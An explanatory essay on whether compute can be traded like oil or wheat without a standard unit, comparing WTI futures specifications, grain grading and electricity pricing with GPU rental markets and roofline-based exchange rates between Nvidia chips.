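# Why compute has no standard unit like the barrel of oil, and what that means for allocating it by market

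## What compute is, how it is bought, and the argument about its missing unit

Compute is processing power made available for a time, and the word now refers mainly to the power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Firms that own the machines rent them out by the hour, the month or the year. Traders buy oil by the barrel, a fixed amount of a described quality, so they can agree on a price without seeing the oil. Compute has no equivalent unit. An hour on one machine can be worth several times as much as an hour on another, and the ratio depends on what the buyer wants to do. One argument is that, without a standard unit, a commodity market can't allocate compute the way it allocates oil or wheat.

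Many people in finance still expect compute to become a commodity. In May 2026, Semafor reported on firms building a futures market for it, where traders could fix a price now for compute at a later date. Carmen Li, chief executive of the pricing-data company Silicon Data, told the outlet that the closest comparisons are oil and electricity, which are essential, volatile and hard to store or transport. Electricity is probably the closer comparison, because unused machine time can't be stored and sold later, as unsold oil can.

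### GPUs, nodes and clusters

Most AI computation runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first designed for drawing images. They suit AI because they carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Nvidia makes most of them, and discussion of rental prices is mostly about two of its models, the H100 and the newer B200. Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour, whatever work the customer does on it.

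The customer is renting memory and data links as well as arithmetic speed. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a GPU can move data to and from its own memory, can limit a job's speed just as arithmetic speed can. Large jobs also need many GPUs to exchange data as they work, through links called the interconnect.

A node is a single machine, usually with eight GPUs inside and fast links between them. A cluster is a set of nodes on a shared network. According to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), Google rents out the H100 in eight-GPU machines, and Amazon's machines have up to eight GPUs each and link into clusters of up to 20,000 GPUs. Some newer systems don't fit these definitions neatly. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 links 72 GPUs closely enough that they work much like one very large node.

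Training produces a model. The GPUs process a very large body of text or other data in batches, and after each batch they adjust the model's internal numbers slightly to improve its predictions. A large training run can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Because the GPUs share their results at every step, the slowest chip or link limits the speed of all the others, and a customer who can get only half the cluster may get much less than half the value.

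Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. Users' requests are largely independent of each other, so an operator can spread them over many machines and sites. The model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word), and for each token the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory. Memory bandwidth therefore often matters more than arithmetic speed.

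Training and running a model favour different machines, and the newest machine is not always the best buy. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (April 2026) says that large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, run best on systems like the GB300 NVL72, while the older H100 can be the best value for training.

### Four ways to buy

The sellers are hyperscalers, which are large general-purpose cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and neoclouds, which are younger firms such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out GPUs. The simplest way to buy from either is on demand, which means renting a machine at a posted hourly price and returning it at any time. SemiAnalysis found that providers keep the posted price fixed for long periods while the share of machines in use rises and falls, then change it all at once. When every machine is in use, even customers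 who can pay may find nothing to rent, as happened in early 2026.

Providers can rent out unused capacity on interruptible terms, usually at a discount, which let them take the machine back at short notice. This suits work that can save its progress and resume later. Cloud companies call it "spot" capacity, which is confusing because in commodity markets the spot price is the price for immediate delivery. Interruptible capacity is not always cheap. SemiAnalysis reported that during the shortage of spring 2026, customers were competing to pay $14 per GPU-hour for interruptible B200s at Amazon.

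A reservation fixes a number of machines for months or years at an agreed price. Judging by the price tables in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, sellers typically want a quarter of the money in advance on terms of three months or more. Most rental business is in contracts of at least six months, and the large neoclouds prefer a year or longer. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

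The biggest deals are private. An AI lab negotiates with one provider for four or five years' use of a cluster so large that the parties describe it by its electrical power, which may be 50 or 100 megawatts or more. Fifty megawatts supports roughly 24,000 GB300 GPUs, and 100 megawatts roughly 48,000. The lab often has a say in the design, including the storage and network, and the provider can borrow against the promised income. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, has a preliminary understanding that undisclosed agreements between two parties account for most of the market's economic value (*Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts*, 2026).

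The little that companies disclose suggests that longer commitments get much lower prices. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, put CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months at about $40 million per megawatt per year. Three-year contracts at IREN, another provider, came to over $20 million, and a handful of five-year contracts came to between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Some of that gap may reflect when the contracts were signed, since a five-year price agreed before a rise would look low afterwards even without a discount. However, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April, citing Silicon Data's figures, that long contracts were not necessarily cheaper than on-demand rental, because some buyers would pay extra to guarantee access to the hardware.

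### The going rate and the size of the market

In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price that week was $3.53. The rate may well have dropped since, because in late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Compute is still scarce in the economist's sense, because it costs a lot to provide and nobody else can use an hour that one user has taken. But scarcity in this sense is different from a shortage, and whether there is a shortage has changed within a single year.

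The CFTC cites a July 2026 estimate by Federico Bandi that the machines installed by the end of 2025 provide compute worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, or 1.4% to 4.0% of US GDP. This estimate covers the output of all installed machines, presumably including those that owners keep for their own use, so the total rent paid must be smaller. The range is wide, perhaps because most prices are private.

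### What a price does, and what "unit" means

A price allocates a scarce good by making each buyer decide whether their use is worth the money. Suppose 100 identical machines are available for an hour and three customers want 50 each. Say an hour on one machine is worth $5 to a drug company, $3 to a chatbot firm and $1 to a club of hobbyists. At 50 cents, they ask for 150 machines in total, and the seller has to use a queue or favours to decide who goes without. Once the price passes $1, the hobbyists drop out and the machines go to the two most valuable uses, without any buyer needing to know the others' plans. "Value" here means willingness to pay, so a rich buyer with a trivial project can outbid a poor one with an important project.

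Sellers respond to the price too. At $2.50 an hour, anyone who can supply a machine for less has a reason to do so, and if the price stays high, it will cover the cost of new data centres. But buyers and sellers can rely on the price only if the 100 machines are identical. If the machines differ, a customer who sees an offer at $2 does not know what the $2 buys, and an owner cannot tell whether a rival at $1.80 is cheaper or just worse. Each side then has to test or haggle over every offer, because they can learn little from the price alone.

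"Unit" has three meanings in this discussion. It can mean a measure of quantity, such as the bushel that US grain traders use, which for wheat weighs 60 pounds. It can mean a standard of quality, such as the grade "No. 2 soft red winter", which lets a buyer accept any bushel of that grade in place of another. It can also mean the amount covered by one contract, which is 5,000 bushels for Chicago wheat futures. In a 1982 judgment that the CFTC quotes, the US Supreme Court described how nineteenth-century exchanges standardized the terms for quantity, quality, delivery and payment until only the price varied.

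Compute has several measures of quantity but no standard of quality. On 1 December 2026 Platts, the S&P Global business best known for its oil prices, began publishing daily prices for US compute. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) reported sixteen prices, which cover four Nvidia chips, each on demand and interruptible, in both dollars per GPU-hour and dollars per million output tokens. An hour on an H100 and an hour on a B200 are the same number of GPU-hours but different products. A standard lot is also hard to define. Sixty-four GPUs for one hour and one GPU for 64 hours both come to 64 GPU-hours, but only the first is useful for a job that needs eight linked nodes at once.

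### The argument

1. For one price to steer compute to its most valued uses, the units that carry the price must be interchangeable, or convertible into one another at known rates.
2. Compute comes from machines so different that neither condition holds.
3. So no single price can do the job.

Much depends on whether machines are "convertible at known rates". If machine B does twice as much as machine A on every job, an hour on B counts as two hours on A, and one price covers both. But if B is three times as fast as A at serving a chatbot and only 1.2 times as fast at a particular training job, no single conversion rate is right for both jobs. If A costs $2 an hour and B costs $4, the chatbot firm should rent B, which does three times the work for twice the price, and the firm with the training job should rent A. The SemiAnalysis comparison of the GB300 and the H100 suggests that real machines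 behave more like the second case, though it does not give the size of the differences.

The conclusion rules out a single price for all compute, but in the example above, both customers would choose the right machine if each machine had its own price. Oil also trades in many grades at many prices. But a market split up this way may not have enough trade in each part to produce a price that anyone trusts. The CFTC has doubts about this, and also about whether compute is fungible, or interchangeable.

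The argument also does not establish that the missing unit is why so much compute is traded privately. Semafor quoted Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, as saying that companies like Meta and Google "benefit from opaque pricing". If he is right, the largest firms would have little reason to adopt even a good standard unit.

Oil tests step 1 because it shows how closely the units behind a price have to match. Step 2 depends on whether any of four candidate units works: arithmetic operations, hours on a named chip, tokens, or a standard unit into which hours on different machines can be converted. How providers ration compute today helps show how much harm the missing unit does. Futures on the rental price of one chip and auctions that need no common unit both test how much follows from step 3.

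## What makes a barrel of oil a tradable unit

A barrel of oil is 42 US gallons, or about 159 litres. It measures only volume, so two barrels can hold very different liquids. Crude oil is a mixture of hydrocarbons that varies with where it comes from. Most crude is black, according to a guide from the broker CCB Futures (2024), but some is dark green, light yellow or colourless. Because oil expands as it warms, the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), which runs the main US oil futures market, measures barrels at 60°F.

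### Density and sulphur

Buyers describe a crude mainly by its density and its sulphur content. The industry states density in degrees, on a scale that the American Petroleum Institute (API) developed. The starting point is specific gravity, which is the oil's density divided by that of water:

API gravity = (141.5 ÷ specific gravity) − 131.5

For an oil with a specific gravity of 0.85, this gives 166.5 − 131.5, or 35 degrees. Water, with a specific gravity of 1, comes to 10 degrees, and lighter liquids have higher numbers. CCB Futures puts the specific gravity of most crudes between 0.8 and 0.98, or about 45 to 13 degrees.

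Crude with an API gravity above roughly 35 degrees is light and crude below roughly 25 is heavy, according to Stanford Understand Energy Learning Hub's *Understand Crude Oil*. Light crude flows like vegetable oil and heavy crude more like molasses. Oil with little sulphur is "sweet" and oil with a lot is "sour". Light, sweet crude usually costs more because refiners can turn it into petrol and jet fuel more easily and have less sulphur to remove to meet air-quality standards.

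But refineries differ too. A simple one can process only light, sweet crude, while a complex one can take heavy, sour crude. About 70% of US refining capacity runs best on crude heavier than what the country typically produces. The Stanford guide describes a refinery that needs oil with an API gravity between 25 and 37.5 degrees and at most 1.5% sulphur. It can also buy crudes outside those limits and blend them. For example, equal weights of a crude with 0.5% sulphur and one with 2.5% make a blend with 1.5%, the most the refinery can accept.

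A heavy, sour barrel can be a bargain for one refinery and useless to another. No single conversion rate between light and heavy crude is therefore right for every refinery, just as no single rate between two machines is right for every computing job. Oil buyers manage without such a rate because they can use a laboratory report on a cargo to work out what it is worth to them.

### The rules behind the benchmark

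When a newspaper gives "the price of oil", it means the price of a benchmark, a standard crude that traders use as a reference. The best known are Brent, from the North Sea, and West Texas Intermediate (WTI). The rules for WTI futures are in NYMEX's *Light Sweet Crude Oil Futures* (2009), a rulebook chapter that the exchange has amended several times since. One contract covers 1,000 barrels, and the oil has to pass these tests:

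| Property | Limit | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur | At most 0.42% by weight | Refiners have to remove it |
| API gravity | 37 to 42 degrees | Lighter oil is easier to turn into petrol |
| Viscosity | At most 60 Saybolt seconds at 100°F | Thick oil is hard to pump |
| Vapour pressure | Below 9.5 pounds per square inch at 100°F | Volatile oil gives off flammable gas |
| Water, sediment and other impurities | Less than 1% | The buyer is paying for oil |
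| Pour point | At most 50°F | Oil stops flowing below this temperature |
| Carbon residue | At most 2.40% by mass | It leaves solid deposits in the refinery |
| Acid number | At most 0.28 mg of potassium hydroxide per gram | Acids corrode equipment |
| Nickel and vanadium | At most 8 and 15 parts per million | These metals damage catalysts |
| Boiling range | Limits on the lightest and heaviest parts, and on the midpoint | It determines which products the oil yields |

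The rules name a published test method for each property, so any competent laboratory can check the result. Either side can appoint an inspector, and whoever asks for the inspection pays for it.

The exchange has to keep the standard up to date. It added the tests for acid, metals, carbon residue and boiling range to protect the quality of WTI, according to CME Group's *FAQ* on the contract. NYMEX's *Amendments to Rule 200101* (2023) explains that the exchange replaced the method for measuring vapour pressure in 2023 because the US Environmental Protection Agency had concluded that the old one "should not be used for crude oils".

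The rules also require the seller to deliver at a pipeline or storage facility in Cushing, Oklahoma, that connects to one of three named storage sites. A barrel somewhere else is worth more or less, depending on what it costs to move. Delivery takes place during a stated month. The quantity can be up to 2% over or under the contracted amount, and the buyer pays for the volume that arrives.

Buyer and seller don't need to know each other. The exchange's clearing house matches them once trading has ended and holds deposits from both. *Contract Market Viability* (Rausser and Bryant, 2004), a review of why futures markets succeed or fail, cites the economist Lester Telser's view that one of a futures market's main functions is to let strangers trade.

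Even with these rules, the barrels aren't identical. Sellers at Cushing deliver a blend called Domestic Sweet, according to RBN Energy, an energy-market analysis firm. It is generally worse than the WTI that comes straight from Midland, Texas, and its quality varies more. Midland oil sells at a premium, and most buyers of exported US crude strongly prefer it. Because the contract sets minimum standards, sellers will deliver the cheapest oil that meets them, so the futures price is roughly the price of a barrel that only just qualifies. Owners of better oil can sell it outside the contract for more.

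### Pricing a heavy, sour cargo

Most crude can't meet the WTI standard, but its sellers can still price it from the benchmark by adding a premium or subtracting a discount. Rausser and Bryant note that this is common practice in physical commodities.

In an example with invented prices, a buyer and seller agree to trade 500,000 barrels of crude, at 22 degrees API and 3% sulphur, for WTI minus $12 a barrel. The discount is $5 for the density, $4 for the sulphur and $3 for the extra freight. If WTI is at $70 when the ship loads, the cargo costs $58 a barrel, or $29 million. If WTI has risen to $76, the cargo costs $64 a barrel, or $32 million. They only have to negotiate the $12, because the much larger WTI market sets the rest of the price.

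The seller can also use WTI futures to protect against a fall in price, even though the cargo could not be delivered under the contract. Suppose the seller sells 500 contracts at $70 before the two sides have agreed on a discount, and WTI then drops to $60. The futures earn $10 a barrel. If the discount is still $12, the cargo sells for $48 and the seller ends up with $58, as planned. If the discount has widened to $15, the cargo sells for $45 and the seller ends up with $55, which is $1.5 million less than planned across the whole cargo. The futures are still worth having, because they cover $10 of the $13 fall in the cargo's price. Traders call the gap between the reference price and their own price the basis, and the risk that it changes basis risk.

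Exchanges have also tried writing the differences between crudes into the contract. Under an older version of the WTI rules, reproduced by the energy consultancy WTRG, sellers could deliver some foreign crudes at fixed price adjustments. They received 30 cents a barrel less for Brent and 15 cents more for Nigeria's Bonny Light. The current rules list only domestic crudes.

Rausser and Bryant explain that exchanges allow substitutes because this makes it harder for one trader to buy up all the deliverable supply and force up the price. But a fixed price adjustment for a substitute becomes inaccurate when the market changes. If Brent is worth $1 less than WTI and the rules take off only 30 cents, every seller who can get Brent will deliver it and gain 70 cents a barrel. The futures price then follows Brent, even if the contract is named for WTI. Any fixed table for converting one machine's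 hours into another's would face the same problem.

Sellers can change the discount on a crude as the market changes, without redefining the barrel. In early 2026, after a $2 billion supply deal between the US and Venezuela, many US refiners were reluctant to buy Venezuelan heavy crude, partly because Canadian heavy crude was cheaper, according to the Stanford guide. Sellers of Venezuelan crude could respond by offering a bigger discount.

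### How Chicago made grain interchangeable

Grain traders had worked out much of this in the nineteenth century. Merchants founded the Chicago Board of Trade in 1848, and its main task at first was to standardize the quantities and qualities of grain (Zhang, 2012, *The Feasibility and Challenges of Introducing Futures Exchange to the Shrimp Markets*).

Farmers had been shipping grain in sacks, and each farmer's lot stayed separate until someone bought it. Railways and grain elevators, tall storehouses with machinery for lifting grain, made it much cheaper to pour everyone's grain into shared bins. Farmers could then no longer get their own grain back, but grading meant that this didn't matter. An inspector assigned each load to a grade, the elevator mixed it with other grain of that grade, and the owner got a receipt for a number of bushels. Whoever held the receipt could collect that many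 bushels of the same grade.

The wheat varied as much as before, but traders had agreed on which differences to ignore, so they could trade the receipts without inspecting the grain. The receipts had the same weakness as the barrels at Cushing. Someone with excellent wheat got the same receipt as someone whose wheat barely passed, and so had a reason to mix in cheaper grain or sell elsewhere.

Trade for later delivery followed quickly. *Features of a successful contract* (Holland and Fremault Vila, 1997) dates Chicago's first forward contracts in corn to 1851 and its first futures to 1865. A forward contract is a private agreement to deliver later at a price fixed now, and a futures contract is a standardized version that traders can buy and sell on an exchange.

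### How storage links today's price to tomorrow's

Grain and oil both keep, so their prices for delivery now and later can't drift apart freely. Anyone can buy oil today, store it and deliver it in three months. The futures price should therefore be no higher than the cost of doing so, which economists call the cost of carry:

F ≤ S × (1 + r × T) + c × T

F is the futures price, S the spot price, r the yearly interest rate, c the yearly cost of storing a barrel and T the time in years. Suppose oil costs $70 now, interest is 6% a year and storage costs 50 cents a month. Over three months, interest comes to $1.05 and storage to $1.50, so the limit is $72.55. If the futures price were $75, a trader could borrow $70 to buy a barrel, sell a futures contract, store the barrel until delivery and make $2.45 with little risk. As traders did this, their buying would raise the spot price and their selling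 would lower the futures price until the profit was gone.

The limit in the other direction is weaker. If the futures price were $68, anyone with spare oil could sell it now for $70 and buy it back later for $68, also saving the cost of storage and interest. But a refinery that needs its oil next week can't do this, and nobody can deliver oil today that hasn't been produced yet. When stocks are low, the futures price can therefore stay below the spot price for a long time. Economists call the benefit of having oil at hand the convenience yield. Here it would be $4.55 a barrel, the difference between $72.55 and $68.

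Storage also helps allocate oil over time. During a glut, merchants can buy oil cheaply, store it, and contract to sell it later, which leaves more for months when it is scarcer. An unused GPU-hour can't be stored, so forward prices for compute have to be set some other way.

The link between futures prices and the price of the physical commodity depends on the delivery rules as well as on the commodity. *Futures Market Failure* (Garcia and Irwin, 2011) describes how, from late 2005, some grain futures expired at up to 35% above the price of actual grain. Bushels were still graded as reliably as before. Sellers in these markets deliver a certificate for grain in a warehouse, and the exchange sets the storage fee that the certificate's holder pays. If that fee is lower than the real cost of storage, the certificate is a cheap way to own stored grain, and traders will pay extra for it. Garcia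 and Irwin's model of this gap fitted the data for corn, soybeans and wheat well.

### Carlton's conditions for a futures market

When the CFTC questioned whether compute was fungible, standardized and liquid enough for futures, it cited the economist Dennis Carlton, whose 1984 article *Futures markets* reviewed why some of these markets succeed and others fail. Rausser and Bryant report several conditions from it:

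- The price has to be uncertain. If everyone can predict it, nobody needs protection and there is nothing to bet on.
- The total value of trade in the underlying good has to be large.
- The industry needs many independent firms. A few large companies, or companies that supply themselves, leave too few people who want to trade.
- The government must not have a heavy influence on the price.

None of these four conditions is about the unit. Compute easily meets the first two. The third is more doubtful, because a few very large companies own much of the capacity and use a lot of it themselves. So compute might not get an active futures market even with a perfect unit.

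Most new futures contracts fail. Rausser and Bryant cite a finding that fewer than a third of those introduced between 1960 and 1977 were trading 10,000 contracts a year three years after launch. High-fructose corn syrup is made in a factory and should be easy to standardize, but a futures contract on it failed, partly because of poor delivery terms. Futures on broiler chickens failed three times in 40 years. Hegde (2004), in *An Economic History Of The Failure Of Broiler Futures*, found that a major reason was that producers could already hedge fairly well with other futures.

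Fofana and Brorsen tested several of the proposed conditions together in *Success and Failure of Agriculture Futures Contracts*. They asked experts to rate farm commodities on how uniform they were, how concentrated their buyers were and how active their cash markets were. Cash market activity by itself perfectly predicted which commodities had futures. This may overstate its importance, since experts could rate a market as active partly because it has futures, and futures can make a cash market busier. But the result suggests that uniformity matters less than whether people are already trading the commodity.

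Seafood is a closer comparison to compute because the product varies and doesn't keep. Zhang explains that different varieties can share one market if their prices move together. Prices of the two main kinds of farmed shrimp moved together only weakly, and Zhang concluded that conditions didn't favour shrimp futures. Salmon futures succeeded in Norway, although the industry was fairly concentrated and prices were less volatile than those of pork or cocoa. Salmon already had a grading system and a trusted price series, and the exchange settled contracts in cash, so nobody had to deliver fresh fish.

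### Electricity: a uniform unit with many prices

Electricity is more uniform than oil. A megawatt-hour is the energy that one megawatt of power supplies in an hour, and a customer can't tell one from another. But electricity has no single price, because buyers need it at a particular place and time and, unlike oil, it is hard to store in large quantities.

Suppose wind farms in the countryside can supply power at $20 per megawatt-hour and gas plants in a city can supply it at $60. While the transmission line between them has spare capacity, the city can use wind power and both places pay $20. Once the line is full, the city has to run its gas plants, and its price rises to $60 while the countryside still pays $20. Many grid operators therefore calculate separate prices for different places and times.

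Traders still have a reference price. *Futures pricing in electricity markets based on stable CARMA spot models* (2012) describes German electricity futures that cover a month, a quarter or a year. They are priced per megawatt-hour and settle against the average spot price over that period.

An average price suits some customers better than others. If power costs $40 a megawatt-hour for half the hours in a month and $80 for the other half, the average is $60, but a factory that runs only in the expensive hours pays $80. If the price in those hours rises by $20 and the other price doesn't change, the average rises by $10, so futures settled on the average cover only half of the factory's extra cost. The factory has basis risk even though the megawatt-hours are identical.

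### How far the units have to match

Step 1 of the argument about compute requires units to be interchangeable or convertible at known rates. Taken literally, that is too strict. Crude oils are traded even though they aren't interchangeable, and even though the discounts between them change with the market and suit some refineries better than others. Even identical units, such as units of electricity, don't necessarily have a single price.

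A weaker version of step 1 holds. A market needs a reference quality that enough people trade, and buyers must be able to check how any other lot differs from it before they pay. The price of that difference must be fairly stable. In the cargo example, the discount moved by $3 while WTI moved by $10, and the benchmark was still useful. If the discount had also moved by $10, the seller could have learned little about the cargo's value from the WTI price.

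Compute could meet this standard even if no two kinds of machine were alike. Customers would need a measurement of how much useful work a particular machine will do, comparable to the laboratory report that refiners use for oil. The obvious candidate is the number of arithmetic operations the machine can carry out.

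## Arithmetic operations as the unit

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so engineers can estimate how many FLOP a job needs before they run it. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model does about two FLOP per parameter, plus some more that depend on the length of the text (Liu 2026, *Think Before You Grid-Search*). A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion FLOP per token, whichever chip runs it.

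Sellers could price compute by the floating-point operation (FLOP). At top speed, an H100 does about 990 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, or 3.6 quintillion an hour. At $2.50 an hour, a quintillion FLOP costs about 70 cents. An hour on a chip twice as fast would count as two H100-hours. But a FLOP measures quantity, as a barrel does, and two chips that do the same number of FLOP can differ as much as two barrels of crude.

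### Precision and sparsity

FP16, FP8 and FP4 are formats that store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Fewer bits make calculations faster but usually less accurate, as the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, explains in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* For example, Lenovo Press lists the B200's speed in quadrillions of FLOP per second as 2.25 at FP16, 4.5 at FP8 and 9 at FP4.

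If a contract for a quintillion FLOP didn't state the precision, the seller could deliver FP4 operations, which are the cheapest, just as sellers at Cushing deliver the cheapest oil that qualifies. A customer whose model gives bad answers at FP4 couldn't use those operations.

The contract could specify a precision, but the exchange rate between two chips would then depend on the precision chosen. At FP16, the B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100. At FP64, a 64-bit format for scientific work that needs very accurate results, the newer B200 is slower. Nvidia lists it at 37 trillion FLOP per second and the H100 at 67 trillion. Preliminary figures from the server maker Gigabyte imply that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 1.8 times as fast as the B200 at FP16 and 3.9 times as fast at FP8.

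Advertised speeds can also depend on half the numbers being zero. Nvidia's specifications list, with an asterisk, an FP16 speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for the H100, twice the figure above. The chip reaches that speed by skipping zeros, which requires at least two of every four neighbouring numbers to be zero, a pattern called 2:4 sparsity. Lenovo Press gives both speeds for the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100: 990 trillion without sparsity, called the dense speed, and 1,979 trillion with it. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) uses the dense speed because its tests don't exploit sparsity. A buyer who compared one seller's sparse speed with another's dense speed would misjudge their relative speed by a factor of two. The FP16 and FP8 speeds below are all dense.

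### Peak speed and achieved speed

Even the dense speed is a theoretical maximum, and jobs vary widely in how close they get to it. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) found that on Nvidia's older A100, models reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens used over 70% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. At 4,000 tokens, they left about 97% of its memory bandwidth idle. *Agora* (McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam, 2026) reports tests of a range of inference jobs on B200s. The median job used about 2% of peak arithmetic speed, partly because some machines were idle for much of the rental.

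This makes it hard to decide which FLOP to bill for. If the seller charges for every FLOP a chip could have performed, a customer who can use only 2% of them pays for 50 times as many as they use. If the seller charges 70 cents per quintillion FLOP actually performed, that customer pays 5 cents an hour for a machine that nobody else can use. The seller would have to charge that customer $35 per quintillion to earn $2.50 an hour.

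### The roofline model

The standard explanation for these differences is the roofline model. In its simplest form it compares a chip's arithmetic speed with its memory bandwidth, and Liu's version adds the network. A chip can calculate, move data to and from its memory and exchange data with other chips at the same time, so the slowest of the three determines how long a job takes:

T ≈ max(F ÷ P, D ÷ M, N ÷ L)

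F is the number of FLOP in the job, and P is the chip's arithmetic speed. D is the number of bytes the chip moves to and from memory, and M is its memory bandwidth. N is the number of bytes the chip exchanges with other chips, and L is the speed of the interconnect.

The formula gives the best case. If a chip can't do these things at the same time, the job takes as long as all three terms added together. Liu treats the largest term and the sum as limits. When a measured time is above both, Liu looks for other causes of delay, such as gaps in scheduling. Chips also fall short of their rated speeds. On the H20 cluster Liu tested, they reached 81% of rated memory bandwidth and 89% of rated FP8 arithmetic speed, but one common kind of exchange between chips ran at 43% of the network's rated speed.

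As a simplified example, suppose an H100 runs the 8-billion-parameter model at FP16. Each parameter takes two bytes, so the chip has to read 16 gigabytes from memory to write one token. At 3.35 terabytes per second, this takes 4.8 milliseconds. The 16 billion FLOP take only 0.016 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would write no faster.

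If 100 users are waiting for answers, the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. The arithmetic then takes 1.6 milliseconds, but reading the parameters still takes 4.8, so the chip produces 100 tokens in the time it needs for one. The arithmetic takes as long as the reading only at about 300 users. Processing a prompt is similar, because the model can process many of the prompt's tokens at once.

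Engineers describe a job by its arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it does for each byte it moves. Writing text for one user takes one or two FLOP per byte, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The H100 can do about 300 FLOP at FP16 in the time it takes to move one byte, a ratio called its ridge point. Memory bandwidth limits any job below the ridge point, and arithmetic speed limits any job above it. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) notes that ridge points vary by chip, so the same operation can be limited by memory on one GPU and by arithmetic on another.

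### Why there is no single exchange rate

Suppose chip B has p times the arithmetic speed of chip A, m times its memory bandwidth and c times its interconnect speed. The exchange rate for a job is the number of hours on A that one hour on B can replace, which equals the time the job takes on A divided by the time it takes on B.

If p, m and c are all 2, each of the three terms is half as large on B, so the largest term is also half as large and the exchange rate is 2 for every job.

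Suppose p is 3 and m is 1.2. The exchange rate is then 3 for a job limited by arithmetic on both chips and 1.2 for a job limited by memory on both. The same reasoning applies to any two of the three capacities, so the rate can be the same for every job only if p, m and c are equal, meaning that the two chips differ by the same ratio in all three capacities.

The result also holds if a chip does its tasks one after another, so that the three times add up. Proportional chips still have one exchange rate. When p and m differ, jobs that are almost entirely arithmetic still have a different exchange rate from jobs that are almost entirely data movement.

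The rate for any job must lie between the smallest and largest of p, m and c, because no term shrinks by a factor smaller than the smallest or larger than the largest. If the price of an hour on B divided by the price of an hour on A is below this range, every customer should rent B. If it is above the range, every customer should rent A. Within the range, the right choice depends on the job.

### The H100, H200 and H20

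Three of Nvidia's chips show how wide that range can be. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory. The H20 is a version with much slower arithmetic, which Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on chip exports to China. The H100 and H200 figures in this table come from Nvidia, with the arithmetic speeds converted to dense ones. The H20 figures come from *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at the Chinese company Ant Group.

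| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed at FP16 (trillion FLOP per second) | 990 | 990 | 148 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Interconnect within a machine (GB per second) | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Memory size (GB) | 80 | 141 | 96 |

By FLOP, an H20-hour is worth 0.15 H100-hours. By memory bandwidth, it is worth 1.19. The roofline formula gives these times for the 8-billion-parameter model, leaving out the data that the chip stores about each conversation:

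| Job | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write one token for one user | 4.8 ms | 3.3 ms | 4.0 ms |
| Write one token each for 100 users | 4.8 ms | 3.3 ms | 10.8 ms |
| Read a 1,000-token prompt | 16.2 ms | 16.2 ms | 108 ms |

All three jobs use the same model, but the H20 is faster than the H100 on the first, less than half as fast on the second and almost seven times slower on the third. If the H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and the H20 for $1.25, the H20 is cheaper for the first job and the H100 for the other two. The H100 and H200 are also identical by FLOP count, although the H200 generates text 1.4 times as fast.

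Published comparisons of real chips fit this pattern. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes the H20 as 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which is very close to its 19% advantage in memory bandwidth. The 20% figure can only apply to inference that consists mainly of generating text. It may not come from a test, because SemiAnalysis published a similar figure for one of Nvidia's China chips before those chips went into mass production.

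LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) gives measured speeds for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Serving one user at a time, a machine with eight H20s generated up to 271 tokens per second, compared with a reported 383.7 on Nvidia's much newer B300. The B300 was only 1.42 times as fast, although it has about 45.6 times the H20's arithmetic speed at the precisions each chip used and 1.67 times its memory bandwidth. LMSYS had tuned its software heavily for the H20, so the B300's lead might be larger if both chips had received equal effort, but the speed ratio would have to be more than 30 times larger for FLOP to give the right exchange rate.

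Chips that otherwise look alike can also differ in their interconnect. The H800, another Nvidia chip, matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, but Zhang and colleagues list its links to other GPUs in the same machine at 400 GB per second instead of 900. A job limited by those links takes 2.25 times as long on the H800. The H20 has the faster links inside the machine, but its network connection to other machines has half the H800's capacity. Interconnect speed is therefore more than one number, and which one matters depends on how many machines a job uses.

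Memory size also matters, though the roofline formula leaves it out. Nvidia advertises the H200 as 1.9 times as fast as the H100 at running Llama 2 70B, but none of the speeds in the table differs by that much. This is probably because the H200 handled 32 requests at a time and the H100 handled 8, according to the notes to Nvidia's comparison. A chip with more memory can serve more users each time it reads the model. The limits on the exchange rate therefore apply only when both chips run the job in the same way.

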